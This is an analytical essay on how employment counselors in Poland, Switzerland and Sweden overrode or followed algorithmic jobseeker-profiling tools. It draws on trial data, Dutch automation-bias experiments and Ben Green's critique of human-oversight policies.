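A legal minimum number of overrides would be hard to set, because counselors who agree with a tool and counselors who are afraid to contradict it can produce the same low rate. In the first months of Polish profiling, counselors overrode the tool in 0.58 per cent of cases. Researchers in Switzerland and Sweden had better data on how counselors responded to a computer's advice, and their findings make some explanations of the Polish figure more plausible than others.

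### What six overrides in 1,000 cases could mean

To override a profile, a counselor must first disagree with it and then act on the disagreement. The override rate is therefore a product:

override rate = share of cases in which the counselor disagrees × chance that a counselor who disagrees acts

Nobody measured either factor in Poland. The table shows how often counselors must have acted on their disagreement, for different levels of disagreement, given the early override rate and the later ceiling of 4 per cent.

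| Counselor disagrees in | Acts, if the rate is 0.58% | Acts, if the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | About 1 time in 2 | Impossible |
| 5% of cases | 1 in 9 | 4 in 5 |
| 20% of cases | 1 in 34 | 1 in 5 |
| 40% of cases | 1 in 69 | 1 in 10 |

The override rate sets only a lower limit on how often counselors disagreed with a profile, since they presumably disagreed with at least the ones they changed. Their own accounts allow a rough estimate of the disagreements they didn't act on. In the 2019 survey of 190 job offices, 58 per cent of counselors said they always or mostly corrected a profile that seemed wrong. If "mostly" means three times in four, and "mostly left it alone" means one correction in four, the average counselor corrected almost 60 per cent of the profiles they disagreed with. Counselors would then have disagreed in 1 per cent of cases at the early rate and about 7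 per cent at the ceiling. Those figures are very low for a formula that staff criticised so widely, so counselors may have overstated how often they made corrections.

How often counselors disagree with the software also depends on when they are asked. Suppose that counselors would have chosen a different profile in 200 of 1,000 cases if they had not seen the software's result. Those 200 disagreements could shrink to six overrides in several ways, which the table compares with simple agreement.

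| Explanation | Cases in which the counselor's own choice would have differed | What the counselor did |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6 | Changed all 6 |
| Deference | 200 | Changed 6 and dropped the doubt in 194 after seeing the profile |
| Cost | 200 | Changed 6 and kept quiet in 194 to avoid the work or the attention |
| Workaround | 200 | Changed 6 and adjusted the answers in 194 until the software proposed the preferred profile |

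A ministry would need to respond differently to each cause of a low override rate. Training might reduce counselors' deference to the profile. Counselors who disagree with a profile but find overriding it too much work need an easier way to do so. If counselors are using workarounds instead of overrides, the questionnaire needs to be improved.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful test would be a blind assessment, which the AMS could have run before launch. Counselors would record their own choice for a random sample of jobseekers before seeing the software's. A sample of 400 would be enough to distinguish 5 per cent disagreement from 20, with margins of error of about two and four percentage points respectively. A second counselor would have to assess some of the same people, because counselors also disagree with each other. If they disagree with the software no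 more than with each other, their disagreement with it is weak evidence against it.

The software would then display the profile and let the counselor reconsider. Counselors who changed their minds might be deferring to the computer, or they might have noticed something they had missed, so researchers would also have to ask them why. Counselors who still disagreed but accepted the profile would show how much the burden of overriding mattered. Workarounds are harder to detect, because someone would have to compare a recording of the interview with the answers the counselor ticked, as a court in Poznań did in one man's case.

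Overrides are easier to audit because the written reasons are already on file. But an auditor who reads only overrides will miss all 194 silent cases, so accepted profiles need the same scrutiny. The same problem applies to the AMS's plan to monitor how often its counselors changed a jobseeker's group.

Later outcomes are harder to learn from, because some people whose profile a counselor changed would have found work anyway. Comparing them with everyone else can mislead, because counselors had reasons for choosing them. If jobseekers are assigned to counselors at random, those who meet a counselor who often overrides the tool should be similar, on average, to those who meet one who seldom does. If one group later has a larger share of people in work, the counselors' decisions are a likely cause.

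### The Swiss trial: advice that counselors could ignore

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a trial in 21 Swiss job offices from early summer to December 2005. Counselors there could send jobseekers to programmes at their own discretion. The trial gave some of them a website that predicted how many months of stable work each client would have in the next year after each of six to eight options, including no programme for now. In one example, the prediction was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. Unlike the Polish formula and AMAS, the system tried to predict which help would work best.

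The researchers randomly gave 146 counselors access to the predictions and left 137 without it. They had already excluded counselors who said they didn't want to take part, so the remaining group was probably more open to the tool than average. Counselors with access got an hour's introduction. The website marked the best options in green and the worst in red, and counselors could disregard all of it.

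The researchers also calculated predictions for the clients of the counselors without access, but kept the predictions hidden. They could then measure how often a counselor would choose the recommended option by coincidence, a figure that does not exist for Poland.

| | Counselors with access | Counselors without access |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the top recommendation within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Chose any of the options marked as best | 29% | 29% |

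Picking at random from six to eight options would match the top recommendation 12 to 17 per cent of the time. Counselors with access looked up the predictions for only 37 per cent of their clients, and 15 per cent of these counselors never looked at any. Almost nobody in Geneva used the system, so the researchers left that region out of most of the analysis. They found no reliable sign that viewing a prediction changed the counselor's choice.

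Counselors without access to the system made very different choices from those it recommended, so agreement cannot explain this result. Behncke and colleagues suggest that counselors trusted their own experience more or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Staff in Canada had resisted a similar system partly because they feared for their jobs, and it never went into use. Swiss counselors' aims also differed from those set by law. In an earlier survey about clients with few qualifications, only about a quarter of counselors named a rapid return to work as their main goal, while 40 per cent named improving the client's personal situation. A forecast of months in work over the next year would not have been much use to them.

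The Swiss override rate would be 88 per cent if every departure from the top recommendation counted as an override, but counselors had not seen the recommendation for almost two thirds of the jobseekers. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of careful review than a low one.

Counselors in both Switzerland and Poland mostly did what took the least effort, even though the results look like opposites. Swiss counselors had to log in to a website to see the advice and could ignore it without giving a reason, whereas Polish counselors had the profile on the screen and had to write a justification to change it. The Swiss trial therefore makes it less likely that counselors defer to computers by default, and more likely that the effort of overriding a profile mattered in Poland. This evidence is inconclusive because Swiss counselors were choosing between courses, while Polish counselors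 were accepting an official classification after an interview lasting a few minutes.

Behncke and colleagues conclude that giving counselors full discretion is unlikely to work, at least in a pilot, and suggest paying them a bonus for following the predictions. The bonus would make it possible to test the predictions, which was impossible in this trial because hardly any counselors followed them. It would also give counselors a reason to follow advice they thought was wrong.

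### Sweden: many departures and few gains

Sweden's employment service introduced a profiling tool in 2012, and counselors were supposed to use it whenever they registered a jobseeker, according to *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*. Many counselors saw little benefit in it. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a report based partly on staff surveys, found that counselors complained of too little time and unclear instructions, and that less experienced counselors used the tool more. Local managers thought counselors gave the result more weight than counselors themselves said they did. A ministry or court that relies on managers' accounts of how staff use a tool may be misinformed.

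A new tool followed in 2020. According to the employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen (2023), it sorts jobseekers into people who can manage largely alone, people who should get coaching from a private provider, and people so far from the labour market that they need a closer assessment or more support. The rules for departing from the result were uneven. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that explain these decisions to jobseekers, notes that staff were instructed to follow the recommendation by default. To offer someone coaching against the tool's recommendation, a counselor had to ask a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions. Some counselors were reluctant to ask.

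The best evidence on what counselors did with this tool comes from *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), which analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 counselors made in 2022. These counselors worked in central offices and met jobseekers remotely. The study reduces each decision to a choice between independent job search and any kind of programme.

| The tool recommended | Decisions | Counselor departed from it |
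|---|---|---|
| Independent job search | 118,618 | 9.3% |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

The average departure rate was 13.5 per cent, about 23 times the early Polish override rate. The table implies that counselors moved roughly 11,000 cases into programmes against the tool's advice and kept about 6,500 out.

The Swedish rules help explain the difference. Counselors needed approval to move someone into coaching and had to record a reason for moving someone out of it, but they were free to make other changes. They also had no clients of their own. Once they assigned someone to a programme, a local office took over, so giving a jobseeker more help did not add to the counselor's appointments, as it usually did in Poland. Swedish counselors may also have had more reason to disagree with the tool, because it was weak. The employment service put its accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with 57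 per cent for random classification, and replaced the model in April 2023.

The Swedish figure, however, relies partly on inference. The records had no field for the counselor's final decision, so Rambjer inferred many decisions from what happened next. Rambjer counted a departure if the tool recommended intensive support and the person started no programme within three months. But the course might have been full, or the person might have found a job first, so the true rate of disagreement with programme recommendations was probably below 53.7 per cent. On the other hand, Swedish counselors could correct a jobseeker's details and run the tool again, so some disagreements may have gone uncounted.

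A lack of funding can also look like disagreement, because counselors cannot follow a recommendation when there is no place to offer. Werket's *Månadsrapport* (2024), a Swedish newsletter on labour-market policy, estimated that 268,000 people belonged to the tool's target group for coaching between May 2023 and April 2024, and that almost 56 per cent of them never got a referral. For the previous version of the service, three years earlier, the share was 38 per cent. The estimate is rough because Werket had to guess the number of people from the number of profiles. Werket links the shortfall to budget cuts.

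Rambjer could also examine whether the departures helped. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which counselor they would meet, so it was largely chance whether they got one who often departed from the tool. The study first measured how many of the people whom counselors left to search alone found full-time work within six months. This share should be high if a counselor is good at recognising who needs no help. Counselors did 1.3 percentage points worse on this measure than the tool would have done with the same number of people in programmes, and only a fifth of them beat it. The tool would have done only 1.8 points better than a random draw.

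Employment was also lower overall when counselors departed from the tool more often. Compared with always following the tool, an average departure rate lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the effect was smaller and no longer clear.

The reasons counselors recorded show that they did have information the tool lacked. In 502 cases they rejected a recommendation for coaching because they thought the person had a good chance of finding work. These people's employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above the average that Rambjer estimated for all jobseekers left to search alone. When counselors overrode the recommendation because the jobseeker had declined coaching, the rate was 32 percentage points below that average. Counselors may be right to respect a client's wishes, even if doing so makes them look like poor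 forecasters.

Counselors also changed who got help. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a gap Rambjer considers larger than their job prospects justified. After counselors' decisions, the shares were 15.3 and 12.7 per cent. But among people born in Sweden, more departures from the tool's recommendations were associated with lower employment, so the fairer distribution did not help the people who gained places find work, at least in the short run.

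A year may be too short to judge training, which keeps people out of work while it lasts and may pay off later. The study is also a working paper that leaves out young people and those who registered at local offices. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a higher override rate as a goal in itself. Polish jobseekers may still have lost a good deal from the rarity of overrides, because nobody ever showed that the Polish formula could predict anything better than a counselor could.

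### Do officials trust a computer more than a person?

Office records cannot show whether a counselor defers to a result because it comes from a computer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people have automation bias, they should follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

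| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No | Yes, from either source |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The last column concerns selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice when it confirms a prejudice and questioning it when it doesn't. In an employment service, a counselor might accept a low score for a refugee but look for reasons to doubt the same score for someone else. An override rate would not reveal this, because counselors in two offices with the same rate could be correcting errors for very different people. The civil servants did not show the pattern, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on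 a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal made the civil servants more careful.

These experiments tested whether people prefer a computer's advice to a person's, but people may defer to both. A Polish counselor could have accepted a profile because it looked like an official ruling, regardless of whether a computer or a person had produced it. The participants also had no jobseekers waiting to be seen and no ministry reading their justifications. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase overreliance, while having to answer for a decision reduced it. In Poland, accountability instead encouraged counselors to accept profiles, because they had to answer only for overrides.

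The main study in that paper is more encouraging. Staff at an American child-abuse hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the software displayed a wrong score, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They could read the report itself and did not depend on the score to understand the family's situation.

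### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments usually require human oversight without checking whether it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and related documents from around the world, including Article 22 of the GDPR, that call for a person to supervise public-sector algorithms. According to Green, most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the software vendor blame the employee who failed to catch the mistake.

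Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms or ban them outright. The alternative is what Green calls institutional oversight, which has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If it relies on human oversight, it must present evidence that the oversight works. It may not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge.
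2. The agency publishes this justification, and the tool goes into use only after public review and democratic approval.

Under these rules, the Polish ministry would have had to publish its points and test them before parliament voted. The AMS would have needed trial results to support its claim that counselors would correct the scores.

One could reply to Green that the evidence is more mixed than the first criticism suggests. The hotline staff noticed wrong scores, and most Swiss counselors ignored the predictions, so they can hardly have relied on them too much. But the Swiss counselors were not overseeing the tool either, and in Sweden departures from the algorithm made results worse on average. Those counselors had the authority that Polish counselors lacked in practice, but it did not make them good at correcting the algorithm.

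A better reply is that overrides have a purpose that average results do not capture. The Polish questionnaire, for example, had no option for homelessness. Public approval of the formula would not have helped a homeless man if nobody on the review panel had noticed the gap. He needed someone at the job office who could set the result aside. The power to override may be worth keeping even if counselors on average predict employment less well than the software, as long as they use it for people the tool was not designed to handle. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this, but the agency would have to measure both whether overrides raise overall accuracy and whether they correct unusual cases.

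Institutional review can also become a formality. The Polish parliament voted on profiling, but the Constitutional Tribunal doubted that legislators knew what they were authorising. Green's requirement to publish the evidence first would make this less likely, provided that legislators read it.

Neither an override nor a parliamentary vote gives jobseekers much influence. Tuite, in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, argues that when oversight means only the power to override, authority stays with staff. In a small Slovenian pilot of a labour market information tool, counselors liked the technology but thought they should control access to it. The unemployed participants wanted to see the information themselves and also wanted a counselor's help. An employment service could give jobseekers some influence by letting them request a second assessment from a counselor who had not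 seen the first result. Those assessments would also help show how often the original profile was wrong, although the people who request them would not be a random sample.
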